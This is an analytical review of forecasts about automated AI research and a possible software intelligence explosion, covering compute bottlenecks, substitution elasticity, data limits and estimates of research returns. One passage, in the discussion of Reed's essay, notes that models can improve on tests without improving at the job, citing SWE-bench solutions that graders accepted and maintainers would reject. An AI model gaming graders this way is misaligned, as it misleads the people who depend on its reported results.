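Additional independent attempts seem to stop helping much sooner. According to *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), 20 agents working separately achieved between 60% and 94% of the gain that about 100 agents did, depending on the task. Agents grouped into teams kept improving for longer. Between 10 and 20 agents, each additional agent raised the score by 1.27% if the agents worked in teams and by 0.64% if they worked alone. With 100 agents, medium-sized teams did better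 than separate agents or one large team.

In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents did better than one on three tasks out of four, by 21% on one of them. They did no better on the fourth, nanochat-autoresearch, an AI research task in which agents try to improve the training of a small language model. Progress also slowed as sessions grew longer, even when the agents could communicate. Making a team forget its earlier sessions helped, and on one task such a team finished 15% ahead of agents working separately.

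These two studies fit Trammell's idea that the useful number of workers depends on how a company organises them. The improvements came from changes in team size and memory, which are easy to make, and AI researchers could search for such changes themselves. But the studies used at most about a hundred agents, so they provide little evidence about how to organise 200,000.

A company with a fixed number of chips also has to choose between running more agents for less time and fewer agents for longer. *AIRA_2* (2026) offers a formula for this choice, in which performance depends on

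$$g(N,t) = \alpha \,\log(\gamma t + 1)\,\log(\beta N + 1)$$

where *N* is the number of agents, *t* is the calendar time, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Performance, on a scale from 0 to 100, is 100 × *g*/(*g* + 1). More agents and more time both bring diminishing gains, but the formula has this property by design. It may help a company plan its experiments, but it is no independent evidence that research at a much larger scale follows the same pattern.

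No experiment has kept total computing power the same while varying research labour anywhere near as widely as the three imaginary companies do. In the tests with agents, each extra agent also used extra computing power, so it is hard to tell how much the labour alone contributed.

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient. Researchers could see at what point additional agents mostly repeated one another's work or got in one another's way, and whether better coordination tools changed that point. The experiment would have to separate the effect of working in parallel from the increasing difficulty of finding improvements once the agents have made the easy ones.

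His paper also suggests looking at past improvements to NanoGPT. If two improvements work independently, different people could have found them at the same time. If one is useful only with the other, researchers probably had to find them in sequence.

Neither proposal would measure the value of faster thinking, on which most of Greenblatt's estimate depends. To measure it, an experimenter would have to run the same agents at several speeds, with the same chips for their experiments each time. NanoGPT would also be a favourable case for fast agents, because its training runs are short and its results are easy to score. In frontier research, copies of the AI system might have to wait months for the result of one large training run.

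## Computing power, data and waiting time

Over ten years of ordinary research, a company gets ten years' worth of new chips, finished experiments and data, as well as ten years of labour. An AI system that did the same amount of labour in one year would get only one year's worth of everything else.

Chips make the largest difference. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing power used to train leading models has grown 4 to 5 times per year since 2010. At that rate, training runs would become about 1 million to 10 million times larger in a decade. If the decade of research were compressed into one year, they would grow only 4 to 5 times, and if it were compressed into one month, only 12% to 14%. Spending can't rise much faster than this at short notice. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed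 to spend roughly three times as much on computing power in 2026 as in 2025, and both the company and the year are exceptional.

An ordinary company may not get another ten-million-fold increase either. Epoch AI points out that investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that sustaining the growth would require dramatic economic changes. But people's sense of ten years of AI progress comes from a period when chips did multiply that fast. To match that progress, an AI staff with few new chips would have to make up the difference with better software.

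A decade of algorithmic progress is much less than a decade of AI progress, which also includes gains from chips. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 10 per year. If software improves training by a factor of 3 per year and chips add a factor of 5, together they improve it by a factor of 15. Software alone would then need about 25 years to match ten years of combined progress, or 17 years if it improves training by a factor of 10 per year. At 20 times the normal pace, which was Greenblatt's best guess for a fully automated company, a decade of algorithmic progress would take six months, and a decade of AI progress would take about 15 months on the lower estimate of software progress.

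Compressing a decade of research into a year or a month also leaves time for fewer large training runs. Developers need the results of each run to plan the next, so the runs happen in sequence. A large run typically takes three months, so a decade has time for 40 of them and a year for four, while a month is too short for even one. Runs have grown about 1.4 times longer per year since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that they will reach about nine months around 2027 and then stop lengthening, because longer runs would make no economic sense. If each run takes nine months, a decade has time for 13 and a year for one.

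### How far labour can replace experiments

A larger staff could partly make up for the missing chips by choosing its experiments more carefully. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If *K* is experiment compute and *L* is research labour, the usual formula for total research effort is

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

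where *γ* is the weight of compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$. At 1 or above, research effort keeps rising as labour grows, even if compute stays the same. Below 1, it approaches a ceiling that no number of researchers can lift.

The table shows what happens when labour grows a thousandfold, compute stays fixed and the two have equal weights.

| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
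|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 32 | none |
| 2.58 | 330 | none |

At σ = 0.5, having a thousand times as many researchers doesn't quite double the research effort. At σ = 0.8, the ceiling is high enough to allow a large speed-up. These figures leave out the duplication penalty, which would lower all the gains.

The speed-up also depends on the weights given to compute and labour. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a guess by Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, that the company's Gemini programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". If σ is 1, this guess implies a weight of about 0.7 for compute. A thousand times as much labour would then speed up research at most 8 times instead of 32. Douglas made the remark offhand in an interview, but few people outside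 the companies have a better basis for an estimate.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the companies' own behaviour. They assembled 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year, they estimated the number of employees, average pay, the rental price of chips and the amount of research compute. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over that time. If companies can easily replace labour with compute, they should have reacted by using far more compute per employee. If they need the two in fixed proportions, the change in price should have made little difference. The estimate comes from the slope in

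$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{H}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right) + \text{constant}$$

where *H* is the number of human employees, *w* is their pay and *r* here is the price of compute. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to pay and companies respond with 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. If this estimate is right, labour is a very good substitute for compute, and a shortage of chips would not stop a software intelligence explosion.

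They then repeated the calculation with a different idea of what researchers need. As frontier models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. The second version therefore replaces the amount of research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it can pay for:

$$E = x \cdot \frac{\text{research compute}}{\text{training compute of the frontier model}}$$

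The factor *x* is how many times smaller than the frontier model a useful experiment can be. If a model a thousandth of the size is informative enough, *x* is 1,000. This version gave σ = −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they also get more experiments.

The same spending history gives opposite answers about whether computing power can replace labour, depending on whether it is measured in compute or in frontier experiments. The price of a given amount of compute fell steeply, and the share of spending that went to staff fell too. By this measure, the companies were shifting their budgets towards an input that had become cheaper, as they would if it could easily replace labour. But frontier models grew so fast that the price of one frontier-size experiment rose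 faster than pay. If the input is frontier experiments, the companies were spending a growing share on something that had become more expensive, as they would if they couldn't do without it.

Both versions are open to doubt. If the first were right, adding the size of frontier training runs to the calculation should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. The second depends on a weak assumption about how companies divide their compute. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure, a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant throughout the data, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed.

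Their further checks did little to settle the matter. The second estimate stayed between −0.77 and 0.13. The first usually stayed well above 1, but fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe this as a similar result, although it is on the other side of 1, the threshold that decides whether there is a ceiling. The data also cover only four companies and count employees who do no research. None of these companies got a thousand times as much labour within a few months, so even a precise estimate might not apply to an automated company.

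If σ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu consider a software intelligence explosion implausible. It could happen only if new ideas became easier to find as software improved, and in that case human researchers could set one off on their own. In their second version, more efficient software doesn't remove the limit, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and frontier training in the same proportion.

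Companies could settle much of this themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, with AI workers as the cheaper form of labour. It would cost even less to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Whether small experiments are enough

Until someone runs such a test, the answer depends on whether useful experiments must grow with frontier models. Developers already test ideas on small models and extrapolate the results to large ones. Chan and colleagues note that this is possible even from very small models and that further research could plausibly improve the predictions.

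An AI staff might be especially good at this. Whitfill and Wu's conclusions assume that *x* stays fixed. If better methods let researchers learn the same things from models a tenth as large, *x* would rise tenfold, and the same chips could run ten times as many useful experiments. Labour would then be replacing compute in a way the second estimate seems to rule out.

But some improvements show their full value only in large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The gap was about 77-fold at the amounts of computing power that developers used in 2017, the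 year the transformer appeared.

Small experiments can show that an idea is good but still rank two good ideas in the wrong order. A company that could run only the smallest of these comparisons would still have seen that the transformer was better than the LSTM. But a hypothetical third design, ten times as efficient as the LSTM at every size, would have beaten the transformer in the small test and lost badly in the large one.

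Other changes seem safe to test on small models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the choice of optimizer, the rule by which training adjusts the model's numbers, made about the same difference at every size. So did the improvements that separate a modern transformer from an early one. But researchers can't always tell beforehand which kind of change they are dealing with.

Cunningham and colleagues, in their summary of this work, put total algorithmic progress in a model's initial training at about 1.5 times per year for small models and 2.5 times for frontier ones. Over ten years, these rates compound to factors of about 58 and 9,500. If the larger gains came only because training runs kept growing, an AI staff with a fixed stock of chips could not expect to repeat them.

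Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case. In the usual model, AI capability is proportional to *A* × *T*, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute, so better algorithms can always make up for a shortage of chips. In their alternative, capability is proportional to min(*A*, *T*) × *T*. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms don't raise capability until the company gets more chips. An AI staff might then design a better training method that no existing data centre could use.

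They also reply that frontier companies may have found methods that suit large models because they were building ever larger models. The companies had little reason to look for methods that get more from a small training run, which is closer to what university researchers do. An AI staff with a fixed supply of chips would have a strong reason to look. This is plausible, so the slow historical progress in small models may understate what a determined search could find. But nobody has searched at anything near the necessary scale, so for now the argument is only a reason to be less sure of the ceiling.

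### Workers and experiments on the same chips

The chips that trained an AI system can run millions of copies of it, but they can't train its successor at the same time. An article in *Inference Magazine* made this objection at the start of 2025. It guessed that an AI company would use about 60% of its computing power for customers, 20% for its largest training run, 10% for experiments and 10% for other work. Any chips used to run AI researchers would have to be taken from one of these uses, most probably experiments. The article argued that the company should run no AI researchers if their ideas were no better than those of the best people.

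Actual budgets seem to leave more room for research. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing power for research and training in 2025, compared with $2.7 billion on running models for customers. For OpenAI in 2024, Epoch AI combined press reports on the company's total computing costs with its own estimates of what each released model had cost to train. Of about $5 billion spent on research and training, only about $500 million, or 10%, paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to work such as trial runs at various sizes, basic research and producing artificial training data. Cunningham and colleagues report that estimates for Chinese companies give similar proportions.

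This split supports both sides of the argument about experiments. Companies evidently value experiments enough to spend nine times as much on them and other preparatory work as on the final runs, so an AI staff that can't run more of them might achieve little. But most of the money goes on finding out what works, and Epoch AI observes that a competitor who learned this from the leading company could build a similar model for a fraction of the original cost. AI researchers who could predict the results of even half the experiments would free a great deal of computing power.

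How many chips a company should give to AI workers depends on σ. Suppose the company moves a fifth of its chips from experiments to running AI workers, and this multiplies its research labour by a thousand. With equal weights on labour and chips, research effort grows 28-fold if σ is 1 and 1.6-fold if σ is 0.5. If σ is zero, research effort falls by a fifth, because the company has given up experiments for labour it can't use.

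In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to its own coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The company didn't give the share itself, which may have started close to zero. Still, it presumably would not have made this change unless the agents were at least as useful as the experiments they displaced. The *Inference Magazine* article treated AI researchers mainly as a source of ideas, but the agents also write code, repair failed runs and make experiments cheaper.

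### Ways round long training runs

Some of the waiting is avoidable. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company could repeatedly improve the same model after its main training run, for example with better tools or further training on problems whose answers can be checked. OpenAI saved time this way with GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less computing power than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. A larger run would have taken longer, and OpenAI was under strong pressure to release something soon. It still needed experiments, however, and the total computing power behind GPT-5, including those experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

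Further training can improve a model within its existing design, but a new design usually requires training a new model from scratch. For example, further training would not have turned an LSTM into a transformer.

The other way is to make training more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues say that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. If efficiency tripled every year, a three-month run would shrink to one month after a year and to ten days after two, for a model of the same ability. Developers normally use the gains to train a better model instead, which is why their runs have become longer even as training has become more efficient.

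An AI staff that improved software fast enough could give the company's models more effective training in less time. If it made training nine times as efficient, the company could give its next model three times as much effective training and finish in a third of the time. AI systems had contributed little to training efficiency by 2025, when AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that searches for better algorithms, reduced the training time of a language model by 1%. Agents have become much better at such work since then, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much either method could reduce waiting time.

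### Where new training data would come from

Faster research also uses up existing data sooner. Chan and colleagues report that the amount of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the present pace of progress after 2028. Expert demonstrations also become less useful once a model is better than the experts, because people cannot demonstrate abilities beyond their own.

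Models can produce much of their own training material in programming and mathematics, because a computer can test a program within seconds and check many mathematical answers or even every step of a proof. Much of AI research has the same advantage.

Tests in biology are slower, because cells have to grow and clinical trials take years. Tests of business and military strategy are worse. A company that enters a new market, for example, may not know for years whether it made the right decision. Running copies of the AI system faster doesn't shorten any of these delays.

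Researchers disagree about how much AI progress depends on data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most supposed algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better selection of text and better practice problems. If he is right, an AI staff would have to improve data as fast as it improves algorithms. But they also cite a study that found that most algorithmic improvements let models get more from the same data. Selecting better text seems to be a one-time gain. Practice problems may be easier to supply, since AI systems could help design them.

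### Whether automated AI research would produce general superintelligence

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes a broader argument from the shortage of data. He accepts that companies may soon automate AI research, but doubts that this would quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. He thinks a data centre full of excellent AI researchers, cut off from the economy, would not learn to cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a large corporation.

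Reed starts from the premise that AI systems become good at what they practise. Companies now create many abilities one at a time. At Mechanize, a firm that builds practice tasks for AI models, an engineer may spend a week on one task to correct a single weakness. Reed sees no reason why this piecemeal approach should end once AI does the research.

Reed also argues that the right practice material doesn't exist for most kinds of work. The internet holds an enormous amount of working code, but for other jobs it mostly holds descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. For example, there is no public archive of successful negotiations that shows every step and its result. The usual answer is that better algorithms will learn from much less data, as people do. Reed replies that even a huge improvement in learning doesn't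 help if there are no relevant data.

Reed is equally sceptical about simulation. AI researchers who don't understand a job can't tell whether their simulation of it is accurate. They would have to rely on tests, and a model can improve on a test without improving at the job. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed gives the example of SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, where human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that the automatic grader accepted.

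Simulating a market is harder still, because what customers want often becomes clear only when somebody offers them a product. On this view the data don't exist yet, so no amount of computing could produce them. To get them, companies would have to use their models throughout the economy, or build factories and businesses of their own, and both take time.

The strongest objection to Reed is that AI researchers could discover a better way of learning instead of mastering every job in advance. A new employee who starts without knowing the company's customers learns from them within months. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built only to do well on narrow tests might find an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps updating the model while the model works. Progress in a few subjects where answers can be checked could then spread quickly to many others.

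Reed anticipated this and doubts that isolated AI researchers could recognise the best learning algorithm without a wide range of real problems to try it on. But a developer could run a partial test by leaving a programming language, a branch of mathematics and several unfamiliar games out of a model's training, then measuring how quickly different algorithms learned them. The best algorithm might still fail at negotiation or medicine, where feedback is slow and unclear, but the test would show that it could learn something new, which a higher score on a familiar test would not.

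Leading AI companies are also less isolated than the data centre in Reed's argument. Millions of people already use their models at work, and some of that use produces the practical experience he considers necessary. The companies' own staff supply more of it, especially for programming, as Reed acknowledges. But customers may refuse to share their data, and a model can't collect ten years of results from a business in one year, no matter how many businesses use it.

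Reed's argument does not settle whether an AI staff could do a decade of AI research in a year. If it could, the work might produce systems that are far better than people at programming, mathematics and designing training methods, but only somewhat better than today's systems at running a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues also think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in such narrow abilities than in all abilities. A learning algorithm of the kind they describe would change that, but no one has demonstrated one yet.

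## Whether the loop speeds up or fades

Greenblatt's best guess is that a company with a fully automated staff would do AI research twenty times as fast. Even after a gain that large, progress would keep accelerating only if each generation of AI added more to research capacity than the next advance required. If it added less, progress would slow down from its new, higher speed.

Economists developed a model of economic growth in which research capacity grows but new ideas get harder to find. Most forecasts of a software intelligence explosion use some version of it.

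### The standard model

Let *A* be the quality of AI software, for instance how much research a chip gets done when it runs that software. In the model,

$$\text{growth rate of } A = \delta\,\frac{L^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

where *L* is the amount of research labour, *δ* is a constant, and *λ* is the duplication penalty. The new exponent, *β*, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 1, the same researchers achieve only half the growth rate once *A* has doubled.

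With a fixed number of human researchers, growth therefore slows, and steady progress requires hiring more and more of them. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) documented this in agriculture, drug development and computer hardware. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

Full automation changes where the labour comes from. More efficient software lets the same chips run more copies, so *L* doubles when *A* does. Software can also improve by producing more capable workers instead of more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that this adds labour in the same proportion, though they call the assumption questionable. Replacing *L* with a multiple of *A* gives

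$$\text{growth rate of } A \;\propto\; A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The growth rate rises with *A* if *λ* is larger than *β*. Forecasters usually express this as a ratio, *r* = *λ*/*β*, which they call the *returns to research effort*. The ratio *r* is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, continues at a constant rate if *r* is exactly 1, and fades if *r* is below 1.

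The table assumes that there is no duplication (*λ* = 1) and that the first doubling of software quality takes four months.

| *r* | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 5 days | 13 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6 weeks | 25 months |
| 1 | 1 | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.8 years | 18 years |

At *r* = 2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that an unlimited number fit into about 14 months. The twentieth would take four hours and the thirtieth less than eight minutes. This can't happen, because nobody can design, program and test an improvement in eight minutes, however many workers are available. Chan and colleagues point out that some problems have to be solved in sequence and that hardware has a maximum speed. They add that economists have only checked such models against growth of a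 few per cent a year. The model may still describe the first part of an acceleration well, as exponential growth describes bacteria until they run short of food.

The value of *r* determines whether progress accelerates, and *λ* affects how strongly. If *r* is 2 but *λ* is only 0.5, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last, and the unlimited series of doublings takes 25 months instead of 14. In this case, duplicated work slows the explosion but doesn't prevent it.

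### What the history of science can show

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, used the history of science to argue against the idea in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which lead to further discoveries. Yet physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, even though the number of researchers doubles every 15 to 20 years, a rate that gives the later period six to ten times as many.

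Chollet's reasons include that problems get harder as a field advances, cooperation gets harder as the field grows, and newcomers need longer to learn what is already known. The model includes the harder problems in *β* and the cooperation problem in *λ*. The years newcomers spend studying matter less for AI, because new copies don't need them.

The model also produces steady progress despite growing effort when the researchers are human, whatever the value of *r*. If researchers come from outside the loop and their number grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of *A* settles at *r* times that rate, so a lower *r* makes progress slower but still steady.

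In chip research, for example, the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times over roughly the same period. That gives an *r* of around 5. Although ideas for better chips got much harder to find, the model would have produced an explosion if each doubling of chip density had also doubled the number of chip designers.

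Physics has no comparable unit of progress, so Chollet's observation can't be converted into a value of *r*. Whether progress looks steady also depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. The same progress is exponential when measured by a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent.

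A better part of Chollet's argument is that computers improved enormously and scientists used them for nearly everything, yet scientific progress did not explode. This is real evidence about partly automated research, because people still did much of the work at human speed, which limited overall progress. It is much weaker evidence about research done almost entirely by machines, because science has never been done that way.

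### Estimates of *r*

To estimate *r* for AI, researchers need a field where they can measure both progress and effort over many years. If both grew at steady rates, then

$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of software efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}$$

If research effort tripled every year and the computing power needed for a given result fell to a third of the previous year's level, *r* would be 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho made this comparison for chess programs in 2024. Davidson and Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) bases its estimate on image recognition. Ho and Whitfill, also in 2025, made separate estimates for image recognition and language models. Tadepalli collects the results.

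| Source | Data | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Three of the four central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes a loop that fades.

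Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's results to calculate how quickly progress might accelerate after full automation. Averaged over the three areas of AI that Ho and Whitfill studied, *λ* is 1.40 and *β* is 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, progress becomes ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. This holds only if *r* stays the same and nothing else slows progress.

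In the same calculation, progress reaches ten times today's pace and, less than two months later, 120 times, which is enough for a decade of software progress in a month. This jump comes from how the equation behaves near the point where it breaks down, so it is much less credible than the first few doublings.

The value of *λ*, 1.40, is also suspicious. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress, which the usual version of the model rules out. If *r* stayed the same but *λ* were 1, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months. With *λ* at 0.4, the lowest value Greenblatt had seen, it would take about four and a half years.

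### Why the estimates are fragile

A small change in what counts as progress or effort can move *r* from one side of 1 to the other. Most of the estimates measure how efficiently developers train models, but the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how efficiently the models run. Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows whether research effort has the same returns for running efficiency.

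The estimates also come from years in which computing power grew very fast. If some improvements work well only in large training runs, researchers may have credited software with gains that also needed more chips. Tadepalli reports that Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in training efficiency from 2012 to 2023, and that only about 2.6-fold of it came from changes that help equally at every scale. If those were the only gains available to a company with a fixed stock of chips, *r* would be about 0.1, and the loop would fade almost at once. An *r* of 1.89 could easily be too high, but 0.1 is likely too low, because researchers with a fixed stock of chips would probably look for different improvements.

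Other omissions make *r* look too low. Most estimates leave out progress after the main training run, including better tools for AI agents. They also count a more capable model only as more workers, which undervalues it if, as Tadepalli argues, adding workers can't always make up for lower ability.

Research effort is just as hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each field, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields. Tadepalli used staff growth at leading AI companies, a factor of about 2.4 a year, and got an *r* of 1.07. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only 23% a year, and if that is the right measure, the same efficiency data give an *r* of about 4.4.

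Counting experiment compute as part of research effort instead lowers *r* to about 0.8, because computing power has grown faster than staff. With the stock of chips fixed, the AI workers could increase only the labour part of that effort. If labour has a weight of one third, as the companies' spending suggests, the relevant value falls to about 0.26.

### What *r* means for a decade of research

A decade of software progress at one doubling every 4.5 months is about 27 doublings. If automation makes research twenty times as fast at the start, the first doubling takes about a week. The table shows how long the rest would take with *λ* at 1, no shortage of experiments and no limit on how good software can get.

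| *r* | Time for a decade of software progress |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 weeks |
| 1.2 | 2 months |
| 1 | 6 months |
| 0.83 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 150 years |

Serious attempts to measure *r* have produced central estimates of both 1.2 and 0.83. With the same initial speed-up, a decade of progress takes two months if *r* is 1.2 and five years if it is 0.83. In the slower case, progress has fallen to less than half of today's pace by the end.

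A fading loop can still start fast. Even at *r* = 0.7, the company would make nearly two years' progress in a little over two months, and nearly four years' in the first year. Observers could easily mistake this for the start of an explosion. To tell the difference, they would have to check whether each doubling took longer than the one before.

### Why better AI and cheaper AI are both necessary

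In Tadepalli's model, software improves in two ways. *Efficiency* is how much work a chip does on tasks AI can already perform. *Capability* is the share of research tasks AI can perform. People always keep some tasks, but their share can shrink towards zero.

A lasting acceleration requires fast enough progress in both. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever more quickly and then waits for people to finish theirs. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, so AI does a larger share of the research without adding to the total labour available. Each kind of progress therefore has its own return, and both must be above 1:

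$$r_E = \frac{g_{\text{efficiency}}}{g_{\text{effort}}} \qquad\qquad r_C = \frac{k \, s \, g_{\text{horizon}}}{(1-\sigma)\, g_{\text{effort}}}$$

Each *g* is a yearly growth rate with continuous compounding. The calculation for efficiency uses the same ratio as before. Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast the computing power needed for a fixed task has fallen, giving half the weight to the only one that measures running costs, and gets a growth rate of 0.92, or a factor of 2.5 a year. Research staff grew at a rate of 0.86. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives 1.07, so a doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling that the next round requires.

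Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so he infers the growth of capability from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. This is a growth rate of 1.93 a year, and software accounts for a share *s* of 0.46 of it. The parameter *k* describes how research work is spread over short and long tasks. At his value of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the work still left to people. The parameter *σ*, which he sets at 0.61, measures how far plentiful work on some tasks can make up for scarce work on others. The capability return comes to 3.45, well above the level needed for acceleration.

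All of these numbers are uncertain, so he repeated the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 | 49% |
| Only capability above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

The 49% is the share of draws that produced an explosion, using ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. He says it is not the probability of an explosion, since other reasonable choices would give a different share. The more robust result is that efficiency is usually the weaker of the two, as it was in 80% of the draws. No explosion occurred in the fifth of the draws with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85% of the fastest fifth produced one.

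The price of running AI at a fixed level of performance may therefore be a better sign of a coming explosion than the records new models set. Existing estimates of efficiency growth range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year, and a value only 6% below his central one would lower the return to 1.

The estimate of 3.45 for the capability return is uncertain. Tadepalli estimated *k* from only 15 tasks, which took people more than four hours and at most 18.5, but the model applies it to projects that take months or years. When he included tasks of one to four hours, *k* fell to 0.52, which would lower the return to about 1.4. The return would fall further, to about 0.5, if extra work on some tasks also couldn't make up at all for a shortage of work on others. The median return across his draws was 2.01.

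His model also leaves out experiment compute, which makes an explosion look easier than it may be. But it treats superhuman judgement about what to research only as extra efficiency on one task. If an AI system chose far better research directions than any person can, it could speed up progress in a way the model doesn't capture.

### Whether today's AI already feeds back strongly enough

Cunningham and colleagues ask about the present. They want to know whether the AI of 2026 already speeds up research enough for progress to accelerate by itself, with people still involved and no growth in chips or staff. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

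$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The ratio of growth rates is again the return to research. They set it to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last quantity is how much more capable models become when training gets more efficient. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Almost no data exist on the middle quantity, which is how much each extra point of capability adds to research effort.

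They therefore calculated that each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 was one point above Opus 4.7, so it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

The real figure seems to have been lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. If AI has since made the company's staff four times as productive, as they estimated in a survey, the gain is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is probably too high.

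But an average over more than a year may hide a recent change. Suppose AI made the staff 1.6 times as productive over the first ten points and a further 2.5 times over the last six. The total gain would still be fourfold, but the latest rate would already be above 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the effect is growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their calculation is fairly good evidence that progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration in early 2026, but it provides little evidence about 2027.

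Even a measured rate above the threshold might not last. AI helps more with some algorithms than with others, which can produce a temporary acceleration that the paper calls a growth spurt. If two necessary steps in training each use half the computing power, eliminating the computing needed for one only doubles overall efficiency, and further progress then depends on the step AI hasn't improved. Some improvements also have little room to continue. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed on that chip. AI agents are best at this kind of easily tested optimisation, so an early acceleration could come mainly from gains that soon run out.

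### How short a round of improvement can get

In practice, as in Burtsev's model, an improvement helps with the next one only once it is part of a working system, whereas the standard equation assumes that every tiny improvement helps immediately. Ord calls the time for one such round of improvement the *generation time*. He proves that progress can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into that time. If a round can't be shorter than some minimum, growth can be extremely fast but never infinite, however much each round adds.

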